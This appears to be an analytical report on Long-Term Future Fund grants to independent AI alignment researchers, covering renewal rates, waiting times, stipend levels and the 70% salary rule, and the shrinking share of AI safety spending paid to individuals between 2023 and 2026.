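Turner received more awards than almost anyone else, but he was a student or a fellow for most of that time. The first three awards were for $30,000 each. The first, in April 2019, let him teach less during his PhD. Bergal and colleagues list the later ones. In 2020 the fund paid for research on when and why AI systems would seek power over their environment, and in 2021 for work on how to define and avoid harmful side effects. In 2022 he received a slightly larger supplement to a research fellowship at the Center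 for Human-Compatible AI, for twelve months.

In March 2023 the fund next supported a team of five, led by Turner, that was learning to steer a model by changing its internal activity. In April it approved a one-year, full-time stipend for him.

Turner had five awards of his own over four years, plus a share of a sixth. The 2022 and April 2023 awards each had a stated term of one year, but only the April 2023 stipend was meant to replace a salary. The records support at most one year as an independent researcher, although counting awards would suggest four or five.

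Matching names can also miss grants, because the records are incomplete even for one of the fund's best-known grantees. The table that starts in January 2022 doesn't include his 2022 supplement, and the fund's own list of his grants begins in 2020 and leaves out the one from 2019.

Habryka continued to fund Turner even though he was not excited about Turner's work on power-seeking or about shard theory, Turner's later account of how values form during training. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward people who showed him to be partly wrong about a research direction. He considered these grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

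### Repeat grants that the lists hide

Of the 247 grants in the broad count, 57 are anonymous. Any renewals among them can't be identified, and a person named on their first grant but anonymous on their second appears to have received only one. Both problems lower the measured repeat rate, as do the 65 grantees missing from the reports altogether.

The effect could be large. Twenty-two of the anonymous grants date from 2023 or 2024. If half of them had each gone to a different member of the 2022 group who otherwise had only one grant, the share with a second grant would rise from 24% to 38%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but 24% is best read as a minimum.

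One funder's records also do not include repeat funding from another. The LTFF's records show no renewal of Bloom's six-month grant, but Manifund's regrantors paid for another six months in July 2023, just before the first grant would have run out.

People who received only one grant were not necessarily turned down for a second. Linchuan Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF funded to work on sparse autoencoders. The fund doesn't publish rejected applications by name, so the records don't show whether someone found a job, applied again and was rejected, or simply stopped.

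### Waiting for an answer

Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, which is about a sixth of a six-month grant and nearly half of a two-month one. With the median wait, someone on a six-month grant who applied for more money at the end of the fifth month would have heard back just as the grant ran out.

Half of all applicants waited more than 29 days, and the share may have been higher among serious candidates. The fund's two acceptance rates for the period imply that it rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. Bergal and colleagues don't specify whether the 29-day median includes these rejections. If it does, and the fund sent them all within 29 days, two thirds of the applicants who received a full evaluation waited longer than that.

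The median also covers a period before the Long-Term Future Fund began to run short of money. In the comments under the fund's report, one person who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails. Another commenter had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know that the fund was putting some applications on hold. To allow for a four-month wait, a researcher on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one after two months, with very little to show for the first.

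With the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed, anyone whose grant is ending has to look elsewhere for funding. Lightcone Commons is one option, but the LTFF expects Lightcone Commons' rounds to be about three months apart, so a researcher who narrowly misses one could wait half the length of a six-month grant for the next. The Transformative AI Fund makes decisions on a rolling basis, which suits renewals better. But EA Funds has warned that replies will be slower in the first few months, and it won't publish a target response time until it is confident of meeting it.

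## How much does a grant pay, and how is the amount set?

Between January 2022 and April 2024, the LTFF's median research stipend was about $35,000. Most stipends were worth between $50,000 and $100,000 when scaled to a full year. The median upskilling grant was about $14,000, though the best-paid ones matched good research stipends. The fund aimed to pay roughly 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry, so people doing similar work could receive very different amounts.

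### Amounts by type of grant

Across all purposes, the average LTFF grant was about $37,000 in the sixteen months to April 2023 and $38,000 in the following eleven months. These averages include both grants for students' laptops and grants to whole organisations, such as $401,537 for salaries and overheads at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table below separates three kinds of individual grant, using the lists by Bergal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

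| Type | Grants | Smallest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Largest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends | 76 | $4,309 | $18,800 | $35,200 | $52,600 | $220,000 | $47,700 |
| Upskilling grants | 27 | $1,000 | $5,500 | $14,100 | $55,000 | $110,000 | $29,200 |
| Expense grants | 17 | $500 | $1,700 | $2,700 | $6,300 | $11,300 | $4,300 |

The first two rows cover grants to one person, for technical or conceptual alignment, with a stated term. They exclude grants for degrees, AI governance work, and grants that clearly combine research with study. They also exclude Vanessa Kosoy's grant, because it covered only half of her stipend. The expense grants paid for equipment, computing, courses, travel or similar costs, but no stipend. Together the three groups contain 120 grants, about half of the broad count for the period. Another reader would move a few grants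 between the first two rows, but the medians would hardly change.

The fund's overall average is close to the median research stipend only by coincidence, and it is misleading in other ways. Research stipends averaged about $10,000 more than the fund's grants as a whole because a few large one-year and two-year awards raised their mean. Only one of the 27 upskilling grants was between $35,000 and $40,000, and every expense grant was less than a third of the overall average.

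The smallest expense grant was $500 towards a laptop for Patricio Vercesi, who was studying machine learning at university. Very small grants are expensive to process. In a question-and-answer session that Zhang hosted in September 2023, one respondent said the charity handling the LTFF's payments preferred that the fund not make grants below about $2,000, though the respondent wasn't sure of the exact figure. Five of the 17 expense grants were smaller than that.

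The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may make fewer small grants. Its web page lists a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000. Of the 120 grants in the table, 35 were below $10,000, including 14 of the expense grants and 12 of the upskilling grants. The new fund has not ruled out smaller amounts, but someone who needs $3,000 for computing may do better with BlueDot's rapid grants.

### Six-month grants

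Comparing grants of the same length removes duration as a source of variation in the amount. Six months was the most common term, and 49 of the six-month grants each funded one person to do alignment research, study or both.

| Period | Grants | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022–April 2023 | 23 | $15,000 | $28,875 | $50,000 | $4,524–$70,000 |
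| May 2023–April 2024 | 26 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $1,739–$90,000 |

The second period includes four grants from April 2024, and its median is $41,000 without them. Adding six-month grants for AI governance research changes neither median by more than about $600.

The median grant rose by about $11,000 between the two periods, but the upper quartile didn't change. The difference was mostly in the smaller half of grants. Seven grants in the first period were between $8,000 and $25,000, and none in the second period were in that range.

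Research stipends account for only part of the increase. The median six-month grant rose from $35,000 to $40,000 for research alone, and from $24,000 to $39,000 for grants that included study. Only nine grants in the first period and ten in the second included study, so a few unusual applicants could have produced most of the change in that group. The change is therefore weak evidence that the fund had become more generous to beginners.

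### Annualised rates

The table converts every research stipend and upskilling grant in the first table to a yearly amount, so that it can be compared with a salary. The yearly amount is the grant divided by its length in months, times twelve.

| Type | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends | $7,600 | $51,400 | $80,000 | $98,500 | $220,000 |
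| Upskilling grants | $3,000 | $20,000 | $29,900 | $110,000 | $142,500 |

Of the 27 upskilling grants, 14 paid less than $30,000 a year, nine paid $96,000 or more, and only four were in between. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months, while Simon Skade received $35,625 for three months of independent study, a higher annual rate than most researchers got. Some of the smallest grants presumably weren't meant to cover all of the person's living costs. The higher rates make sense if the fund was trying to match what people could earn elsewhere, because an experienced engineer with no alignment research to show might still be giving up a large salary.

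Six well-documented grants show the range for people doing at least some alignment research:

| Grantee | Amount | Months | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Godoy | $6,000 | 6 | $12,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 | 6 | $40,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | 6 | $100,000 |
| Thomas Kwa | $75,000 | 6 | $150,000 |
| John Wentworth (2024) | $200,000 | 12 | $200,000 |
| Alexander Turner (2023) | $220,000 | 12 | $220,000 |

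Turner's rate was eighteen times Godoy's, although both grants were for full-time work. Godoy was to combine study with research and start a discussion group in Buenos Aires, so his grant is not counted among the 76 research stipends. It still shows how little the fund sometimes paid for six months of someone's time.

These rates may differ from recipients' annual incomes, because someone who received $50,000 for six months may have had another grant, a job or neither for the rest of the year.

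### Why the rates differ

Location matters, but most grant descriptions don't include where the person would live. Godoy's $1,000 a month in Buenos Aires would not have paid for a room and food in most of the cities where alignment researchers gather. WhiteBox Research, a training programme in Manila, received $61,460 for nine months of work by 1.9 full-time-equivalent staff. Even if all of that had gone on pay, it would have been about $43,000 a year per full-time equivalent.

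But pay could also vary widely within one city. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 for four months in London, or $8,000 a month. Sienka Dounia received $8,500 for three months, or about $2,800 a month, and that money also had to help cover a move from Chad to London. Dounia may have had other support or asked for less.

Grants to recent MATS participants make a closer comparison, since these people were at a similar stage and applied at about the same time. In March and April 2024, five of them received four-month grants to continue their MATS work:

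- Abhay Sheshadri, $15,075
- Aidan Ewart, $23,159
- Teunis van der Weij, $30,458
- Arjun Panickssery, $34,100
- Yoav Tzfati, $62,150

The largest of these grants was four times the smallest. The length of the grant and the stage of the research can't explain that difference. The list doesn't show where the five recipients lived, what they had earned before, or how much they asked for.

Experience seems to have mattered at the top of the range. Turner and Wentworth had both produced work that the fund's managers valued, and they received the highest annual rates of anyone in the research group. For most people, though, a second grant did not bring a raise. Eight people had at least two research grants with stated terms and no mention of part-time work:

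| Person | Earlier annualised rate | Later annualised rate |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett Baker | $96,000 | $70,000 |
| Samuel Brown | $94,100 | $82,300 |
| Sviatoslav Chalnev | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $96,000 | $86,300 |
| Maximilian Kaufmann | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $100,000 | $71,700 |
| David Udell | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| John Wentworth | $180,000 | $200,000 |

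Five of the eight received a lower rate the second time. Udell's rate fell by more than it appears, because his second grant also had to cover computing. All five lower-rate grants date from May 2023 or later, when the fund had less money to spare. Brown's and Pochinkov's grants also lengthened from six months to twelve, and some people may accept a lower rate in return for longer security.

Four of the 76 research stipends were explicitly part-time, and six others included computing, travel, equipment, relocation or other expenses. Leaving out all ten doesn't change the median rate of $80,000 a year. One of the part-time grants, Magdalena Wache's $62,040 for nine months, was above that rate even before adjusting for her hours. Some of the other grant descriptions probably omit part-time work or bundled expenses.

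Other costs included in a grant can still greatly reduce the share left as pay. Yuxiao Li's $45,000 grant for interpretability research consisted of a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year of a PhD, but about two thirds was for tuition, which left roughly $17,000 to live on.

### The 70% rule

In an appendix to the Bergal and colleagues report, Caleb Parikh explained how the fund usually chose an amount. The procedure starts once a manager has decided that a person is worth funding:

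1. The manager estimates what the person would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they plan to do the work.
2. The manager compares the amount requested with 70% of that salary.
3. If the two are close, the fund pays what the person asked for.
4. If they are far apart, the manager considers changing the amount, taking into account things like the person's track record.
5. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds review the result.

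The managers used this rule especially for new grantees who had not yet proved themselves. Parikh wanted people to be able to move into useful work without an enormous sacrifice. He also wanted to save money and discourage "grifters", people attracted mainly by the pay. For Oliver Habryka, who used the same rule, a further benefit was that applicants could work out roughly what to expect, which saved a lot of negotiation.

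Suppose an applicant could earn $120,000 a year doing similar work at a company in their city. Seventy per cent of that is $84,000, or $42,000 for six months. If the applicant asks for $40,000, the fund pays $40,000. If they ask for $60,000, the manager will probably suggest less unless there is a good reason for the higher figure. If they ask for $20,000, a third of what they would earn in industry over six months, the manager might offer more, but Parikh wrote that the fund was more likely to reduce a high request than to increase a low one.

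The rule therefore works more like an upper limit than a target, and applicants who ask for little can receive much less. Many seem to have asked for little. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reports that grantmakers consistently thought most people asked for less than they should. The post's author was not a grantmaker and was relaying casual conversations, but the fund's own account of Robert Miles gives a clear example. Miles requested a $71,000 stipend, which according to Zhang and colleagues was substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere.

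Managers also varied the percentage. One guest manager said the fund probably wouldn't pay the full 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, but that 100% or more might be reasonable for someone who would otherwise earn $50,000. The manager also considered the applicant's living costs, whether they had a family, and how good their research was.

If the 70% rule had determined every amount, the median research stipend would imply an industry salary of about $114,000. Bloom's grant would imply $143,000, Turner's $314,000 and Godoy's $17,000. These are not estimates of what the three could have earned, because the managers had so much discretion.

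The rule is especially awkward for PhD students. In *What kinds of grants tend to be most controversial among fund managers?*, Linchuan Zhang described how the managers might argue about a student's grant, but did not offer a solution. Seventy per cent of an industry salary would be far more than graduate students usually get, and might look strange to the rest of the department. Universities can pay students so little partly because a degree also brings prestige and a chance at an academic career. But many of the fund's students didn't especially want to become professors, and had gone to graduate school because few other places offered good technical mentoring. A normal student income would give them much less than the fund's other grantees, even if their research was more valuable.

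Adam Gleave, an earlier manager, had used a different method for students who already had some income. In 2021, when he recommended extra money for Sören Mindermann, a PhD student at Oxford, he asked how many extra hours of work it would buy. Mindermann's university stipend was about $21,000 a year. Gleave thought another $20,000 a year could save a student enough time on chores and inconveniences to add two to eight productive hours a week, so the fund would be paying about $50 to $200 for each extra hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would have been very happy to pay $50 an hour, slightly in favour at $100, and slightly against at $200. Whether the grant seemed worthwhile therefore depended heavily on a guess about how the student would use the money.

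### The cost of being self-employed

A grant is worth less than a salary of the same size, because employers often also pay for health insurance, accounting and part of the payroll taxes. Habryka thought that self-employed people should generally receive 20% to 40% more to make up for this.

On that assumption, a $50,000 grant for six months is equivalent to a salary of $35,700 to $41,700 for the same period, or $71,000 to $83,000 a year, before income tax. The remaining $8,300 to $14,300 of the grant covers what an employer would otherwise have provided. The real cost depends on the country and on how its tax authority treats grants.

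If the same person then waits three months for another grant, as several repeat grantees appear to have done, the money has to last nine months and the equivalent salary falls further, to between $48,000 and $56,000 a year.

Habryka's adjustment would raise a grant set by the 70% rule by 20% to 40%, to between 84% and 98% of the industry salary. In the earlier example of someone who could earn $120,000, the six-month grant would rise from $42,000 to between $50,400 and $58,800. Without the adjustment, the grantee gets the equivalent of 50% to 58% of an industry salary.

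Habryka listed both principles when he explained Turner's $220,000 grant, but didn't show how he combined them. If he applied both in full, the figure implies that Turner could have earned between about $224,000 and $262,000 in industry. Parikh's procedure doesn't mention a separate addition for self-employment, so most grantees may not have received one.

### The dispute over pay levels

Parikh accepted that some of the fund's grants would look large to people used to other charities. He argued that many grantees could easily get jobs in technology or finance, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. He expected smaller grants to push some of them into those jobs. He also thought the fund probably paid less than many established AI safety organisations did.

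The amounts in the public lists partly support this. Seventy per cent of the $400,000 salary Parikh mentioned is $280,000, and no one in the research group received more than $220,000 for a year. The median rate of $80,000 is a fifth of that salary, but the salary was for the most employable grantees and would be a poor comparison for someone just out of university.

Nonprofit pay is probably a fairer comparison. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, also aims to pay its staff about 70% of industry salaries. Its median salary has been about $160,000, twice the annual rate of the median research stipend, and its employees don't have to pay for their own office. Lightcone is in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area and employs experienced people, so the difference would be smaller for many other nonprofits.

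Recent fellowships also pay more. Anthropic's 2026 US rate for fellows is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, close to what the LTFF paid Wentworth. The MATS extension pays the equivalent of about $92,000 a year, which is above the LTFF's old median but within its usual range. Prices and salaries have risen since 2022, so neither comparison is exact.

One argument for lower pay is that it selects for people who care about the work. *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* argues that such people make better decisions when nobody is checking. For example, a researcher who shares an organisation's aims may choose the most useful question rather than the most interesting one. This seems particularly relevant to independent researchers, who choose their own questions. A commenter replied that the post treated willingness to work for less as the same as sharing the organisation's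 values. Someone with children or debts may care just as much and still be unable to accept a low stipend.

Low pay can also deter suitable people. In *Public service announcement*, a frugal charity explains why it changed its salary policy. It still valued restraint, but thought that an organisation could focus too much on keeping costs down and too little on growing. It points out that an organisation gains nothing by offering a salary no suitable person will accept. The LTFF had no shortage of applicants, so it clearly did not have that problem overall. It could still have been losing the people with the best alternatives, who would not appear in its records if they never applied.

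The LTFF's managers disagreed about how to handle unusually high requests, including which principle to apply. Aiming for the most good research per dollar could mean paying one person several times as much as another for similar work. Some managers gave more weight to fairness between grantees. Others thought the fund and the grantee should make roughly equal sacrifices, or worried about going against the norms of a field like academia.

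The amount also determines how many people the fund can support. In the session hosted by Zhang, the manager Daniel Eth estimated that one additional alignment researcher cost about $100,000 a year. With returns of 10% a year, $1 million would pay that researcher indefinitely. At the LTFF's median rate of $80,000 a year, the same return would support 1.25 researchers.

Habryka became less sure about the fund's stipends after FTX collapsed and many good projects could no longer afford to pay people what they had before. He thought it might be right to cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people, so that the field could cope better with sudden losses of funding. But growing public concern about AI might bring in more money, and also more researchers, whose competition would lower the cost of hiring them. He thought that would be good too. He was still undecided when he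 recommended Turner's $220,000.

The fund doesn't seem to have cut stipends much overall. The median annual rate for research stipends was $80,000 in 2022 and about $75,000 from January 2023 to April 2024. Several people received less for their second grant, but the fund saved far more by approving a much smaller share of applications and so supporting fewer people.

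## What share of AI safety spending goes to individual researchers?

By the narrow count, independent alignment researchers received between 3.5% and 6.6% of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2023, and between 0.2% and 0.5% in 2025. The share fell mostly because total spending rose six- or sevenfold, but the amount paid to individuals also dropped by more than half.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
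|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic spending, $ million | 76–83 | 88–132 | 480–572 |
| Narrow share | 3.5–6.6% | 1.5–4.0% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Broad share | 5.0–8.2% | 1.9–4.6% | 0.2–0.5% |
| With companies and governments, $ million | 104–168 | 127–229 | 582–776 |
| Narrow share | 1.7–4.8% | 0.9–2.8% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Broad share | 2.5–6.0% | 1.1–3.2% | 0.2–0.4% |

Each low share divides the low amount for individuals by the high total, and each high share divides the high amount by the low total. Shares of the philanthropic total better show how donors divide their money. The wider total is closer to all spending on AI safety, but it depends on guesses about company payrolls.

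### The amounts paid to individuals

The next table shows the narrow amounts by funder, in millions of dollars, with the broad total in the last row.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | 1.89–2.56 | 1.98–3.00 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Lightspeed Grants | 0.96–2.18 | – | – |
| SFF | 0 | 0–0.24 | 0.70–1.29 |
| Manifund regrants | 0.03–0.30 | 0.03–0.30 | 0.03–0.30 |
| Narrow total | 2.88–5.04 | 2.01–3.54 | 1.15–2.23 |
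| Broad total | 4.16–6.23 | 2.47–4.03 | 1.30–2.44 |

The figures for 2023 come almost entirely from public lists. The LTFF's lists for 2024 run only to April. The fund gave about $5.4 million that year for all purposes, which leaves about $3.2 million after April. In the table, we assume that between 36% and 56% of this went to grants in the narrow count, because those were the lowest and highest shares in the lists for 2023 and early 2024.

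The 2025 figure applies the same percentages to a much smaller sum. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders last updated on 1 November, lists only 20 LTFF grants for 2025, worth $1,156,340 in total. The public database behind this count is missing about 123 of the grants the fund has made over its lifetime, but its 2025 data match a separate EA Funds payout chart exactly, so the count is probably right. The fund therefore made at most 20 narrow grants in 2025, which is the low end of the 20 to 70 a year suggested by its lifetime totals. It probably made most of its grants after April 2024 before the end of that year.

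With so few grants, one or two unusual ones could push the true LTFF figure well outside the range in the table. The Manifund row is also approximate, because it scales the fifteen-month cycle that began in April 2025 down to twelve months and assumes that the earlier cycles had the same mix of projects.

The narrow and broad totals are close in 2025 because both include the SFF's few large grants to established researchers, which make up more than half of each.

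### What philanthropists spent

The best source of totals for 2023 and 2024 is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. McAleese counts work to reduce risks from advanced AI, including risks to human survival, but excludes research on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. He adds up the AI safety grants in the main funders' databases, and removes Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF from his yearly chart to avoid double counting.

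In 2023, by his figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million, the SFF about $30 million including Lightspeed, and the LTFF about $4.3 million, for a total of $80.3 million. The high figure of $83 million adds about $1.5 million in Manifund regrants and $1 million from individual donors. The low figure of $76 million subtracts grants from the other funders to the LTFF, which may be counted twice. Open Philanthropy gave it $3.1 million that year, though it isn't clear whether the $46 million includes this, and the SFF and Lightspeed gave it another $0.76 million.

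McAleese posted his 2024 figures in a comment under the overview. They total $111.2 million, including $22.9 million from companies and the American government. The rest came from Open Philanthropy ($63.6 million), the SFF ($13.2 million), the Future of Life Institute ($5 million), the LTFF ($4 million), Manifund ($1.5 million) and others ($1 million). After subtracting $0.6 million that the SFF gave to other funders, the philanthropic total is about $88 million.

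That estimate is probably too low. McAleese worked from $19.86 million in SFF grants for all purposes, but the SFF's homepage lists a 2024 total of $41 million. If the same proportion went to AI safety, this adds $14 million. He also omits Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and probably directed a little under $30 million that year. Together these bring the total to $132 million. This may still miss some of Open Philanthropy's spending, because it keeps adding back-dated grants to its database long after a year has ended. The number of 2025 grants listed by Open Philanthropy's main AI fund rose from 184 to 189 between the mid-2026 and November editions of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

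The bulletin provides the totals for 2025 and the expected totals for 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF and its successor | 1.2 | 4 |
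| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. Its $409 million consists of $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund that covers several catastrophic risks. The low total for 2025 excludes the second fund, although some of that money certainly went to AI safety. Both totals exclude $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund, to avoid counting it twice. The high total also includes $7.1 million from the Future of Life Institute.

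The mid-2026 edition lists $3 million for the LTFF, but this was a forecast for 2026, and the fund's actual 2025 spending was much lower. Its $10 million for AISTOF seems to be the $30 million the fund had raised, divided by three years. The later figure of $15 million comes from Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026 and described in *Announcing Trace*. That figure is also uncertain, because Trace includes rough estimates for funders that don't publish their giving and itemises only 9% of AISTOF's money.

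The bulletin's figures are also broader than McAleese's, because they cover whole AI programmes, including policy work and events, while he describes his subject as research. Some of the jump between 2024 and 2025 therefore comes from the change of source.

### Company and government spending

AI companies pay for safety research mostly through salaries, so McAleese estimated what it would cost to run their safety teams as nonprofits. He multiplied the size of each team by the typical salary and doubled the result to cover payroll taxes, offices, computing and other costs. For Anthropic, he assumed a team of 10 to 40 people at about $600,000 each. His estimate for four companies in 2023 was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

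The wider total for 2023 adds that range and $11 million for academic research to philanthropic spending. Most of the academic money came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), but Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the NSF's programme, so the low figure subtracts $2.5 million. The high figure also includes $20 million for the British government's new AI taskforce. A reader assumed $20 million a year, as Britain had announced £100 million without saying how many years it would cover.

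The wider total for 2024 uses the same company range, subtracts the same $2.5 million from the low figure and adds the same $20 million for the British taskforce to the high one. It also includes three grant programmes that McAleese counted separately: $10 million from the NSF, $9.9 million from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and $3 million from an industry fund.

Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate of company spending for 2025, but staff numbers allow a rough one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), also by McAleese, lists about 120 safety and governance staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Conjecture. They would cost about $61 million at his 2023 figures for cost per person, assuming Meta's costs are as high as OpenAI's. It also lists 136 people at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, who would add about $41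 million at $300,000 each.

These numbers could easily be too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the list, and another was surprised by how few technical safety researchers it had for Anthropic. The high total for 2025 therefore doubles the combined estimate to $204 million. This makes less difference than it did in 2023 because philanthropic spending had grown so much.

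### An upper limit for 2025

The 2025 result holds however the grants are classified. If individuals had received all the LTFF and Manifund money that year, including what actually went to organisations, films and events, their total would have been $7.1 million, or between 1.2% and 1.5% of philanthropic spending. The LTFF gave $1.16 million of this, and Manifund handled $5.9 million from all its donors, well above what its regrantors gave. Adding all the possible SFF cases raises the upper limit to 1.7%.

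Even this is less than half of the lowest estimate for 2023. For the narrow share in 2025 to return to 3.5%, individuals would have had to receive at least $16.8 million, more than seven times the high estimate. The lists used here would have to be missing over $14 million in grants from other funders to independent researchers.

### The effect of other funders

Coefficient Giving's early-career support, about $2.4 million a year, is the largest known addition for 2023 and belongs mainly in the broad count. The LTFF's unlisted grants could add as much as $0.7 million. If all this money went to people in the broad count, the highest estimate of the broad share for 2023 would rise from 8.2% to about 12%.

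OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were open to individual researchers and graduate students as well as laboratories and nonprofits, but McAleese gives only the programme's total, $9.9 million. If a tenth of that went to independent researchers, the narrow amount for 2024 would increase by 28% to 49%.

AISTOF makes the 2025 amount similarly uncertain because it has published few of the more than 150 grants it has made since September 2023. If a tenth of its estimated 2025 giving went to individuals, that would be $1.5 million, which could more than double the low narrow amount. Adding this and another $2.4 million from Coefficient Giving to the high broad amount gives $6.3 million for 2025, or about 1.3% of the total. The missing funders could therefore greatly change the amount paid to individuals, but the share would remain small.

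### Why the share fell

At the midpoints of the ranges, independent researchers received about $4.0 million in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2025, while total philanthropic spending rose from about $80 million to $526 million. The narrow share fell more because the total grew than because payments to individuals fell. Growth in the total alone would have reduced the share from 5% to about 0.75%, a factor of 6.6, while the fall in payments alone would have reduced it to about 2.1%, a factor of 2.3.

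Part of the apparent growth comes from counting more funders. But Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the SFF, the LTFF and Manifund appear in both sources, and their combined total rose from about $82 million in 2024 to between $366 million and $451 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for most of that increase, so the growth is mostly real unless McAleese's 2024 figure for it was far too low.

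The timing of large grants exaggerates some changes from year to year. For example, Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 covered five years, but a database shows the whole sum in one year. Most grants to individuals cover a year or less. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that FAR.AI, a research organisation, obtained in 2025. They are worth at least thirteen times the high narrow amount for that year, though FAR.AI may spend them over several years.

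Payments to individuals fell mainly because Lightspeed's only round was in 2023 and the LTFF's total giving fell by almost four fifths between 2024 and 2025. The SFF's grants in 2025 replaced some of the money, but they went to three or four people.

The 2023 share may have been unusually high. McAleese cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The LTFF's three rounds that year came to $1.76 million for all purposes, so its grants to independent researchers cannot have exceeded 4.4% of the $40 million. If it made seven to ten narrow grants averaging $30,000, they were less than 1%. Individuals' share then rose while the LTFF was growing faster than the rest of the field, and fell when the larger funders expanded.

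### What 2026 could look like

Payments to individuals may reach a record in 2026 without returning to their earlier share of AI safety spending. BlueDot's career and rapid grants came to about $9.6 million by late November, and EA Funds' payout chart shows $1.5 million from the LTFF. Lightcone Commons now expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, well above its original plan, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. If a quarter of that went to people in the broad count, as could have happened at Lightspeed, it would add about $11 million.

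All of this, plus the high estimates for the SFF and Manifund, adds up to about $23 million. That would be almost four times the high broad amount for 2023, but only 1.3% of the $1.85 billion that the funders expect to give. The $23 million is a generous figure, since many BlueDot grants went to other kinds of work and Lightcone Commons could favour organisations, as the SFF does.

The SFF's published list for 2026 also leaves out an advance that the fund paid to an individual, John Wentworth, before withdrawing its recommendation for him on 3 October.

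The expected total is uncertain too. Between the two editions of the bulletin, Longview's figure for 2026 fell from $350 million to $200 million, while the SFF's rose from $30 million to $64 million. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. A reader of McAleese's overview had forecast that Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute would give $130 million in 2024, but McAleese later counted only $82 million from Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the institute. Even if spending in 2026 were a third lower than expected, $23 million would be under 2% of it.

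### The share of people

Independent researchers make up a larger share of the workforce than of the spending. The comparison requires full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two people who each work for six months count as one.

McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Growth at a constant annual rate would put the 2023 figure at about 380. These estimates mostly cover staff at organisations, so a full count would need to add independent researchers.

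At the LTFF's median rate of $80,000 a year, the narrow amount for 2023 would have paid for 36–63 FTEs, or 9–14% of the technical workforce. For the LTFF alone, estimates based on headcount and on money are similar. Its 38–70 people, at an average of 6.6 months each, amount to 21–39 FTEs, and its money would have paid for 24–32.

The same conversion would overstate the number of FTEs for 2025, because the SFF's grants were well above $80,000 each. Counting each possible SFF recipient as one FTE, and converting only the LTFF and Manifund money, gives 9–16 FTEs. That is 1.5–2.6% of technical researchers, or about 1% of the 1,100 people McAleese estimates do technical or non-technical work.

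| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers, FTEs | 36–63 | 9–16 |
| Technical staff at organisations, FTEs | about 380 | about 600 |
| Share of technical workforce | 9–14% | 1.5–2.6% |
| Share of philanthropic money | 3.5–6.6% | 0.2–0.5% |

McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's size from its website, LinkedIn and its published work. In the comments, he agreed that this method counts employees of AI safety organisations and misses many others, such as academics who split their time between safety and other language model research. Another reader noticed that his estimates for past years kept rising as he found more people, and suggested that the 2025 figure might be 50–100% too low. If there were 1,200 technical researchers in 2025, the independent share would fall to about 1%.

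No reliable count exists for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, lists it among the figures that should be published. The review reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to complete research fellowships during the year. At three months each, that would be 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as the entire technical workforce in 2025. The narrow count excludes fellows, so the answer depends heavily on whether "individual researcher" means someone working independently or anyone without a permanent job.

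The share of people exceeds the share of money mainly because an independent researcher costs less than an employee. By McAleese's rule of thumb, an employee with a salary of $160,000 costs an organisation about $320,000 a year, four times the median LTFF rate. But total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on AI models. An independent researcher pays some of the non-wage costs out of the stipend.

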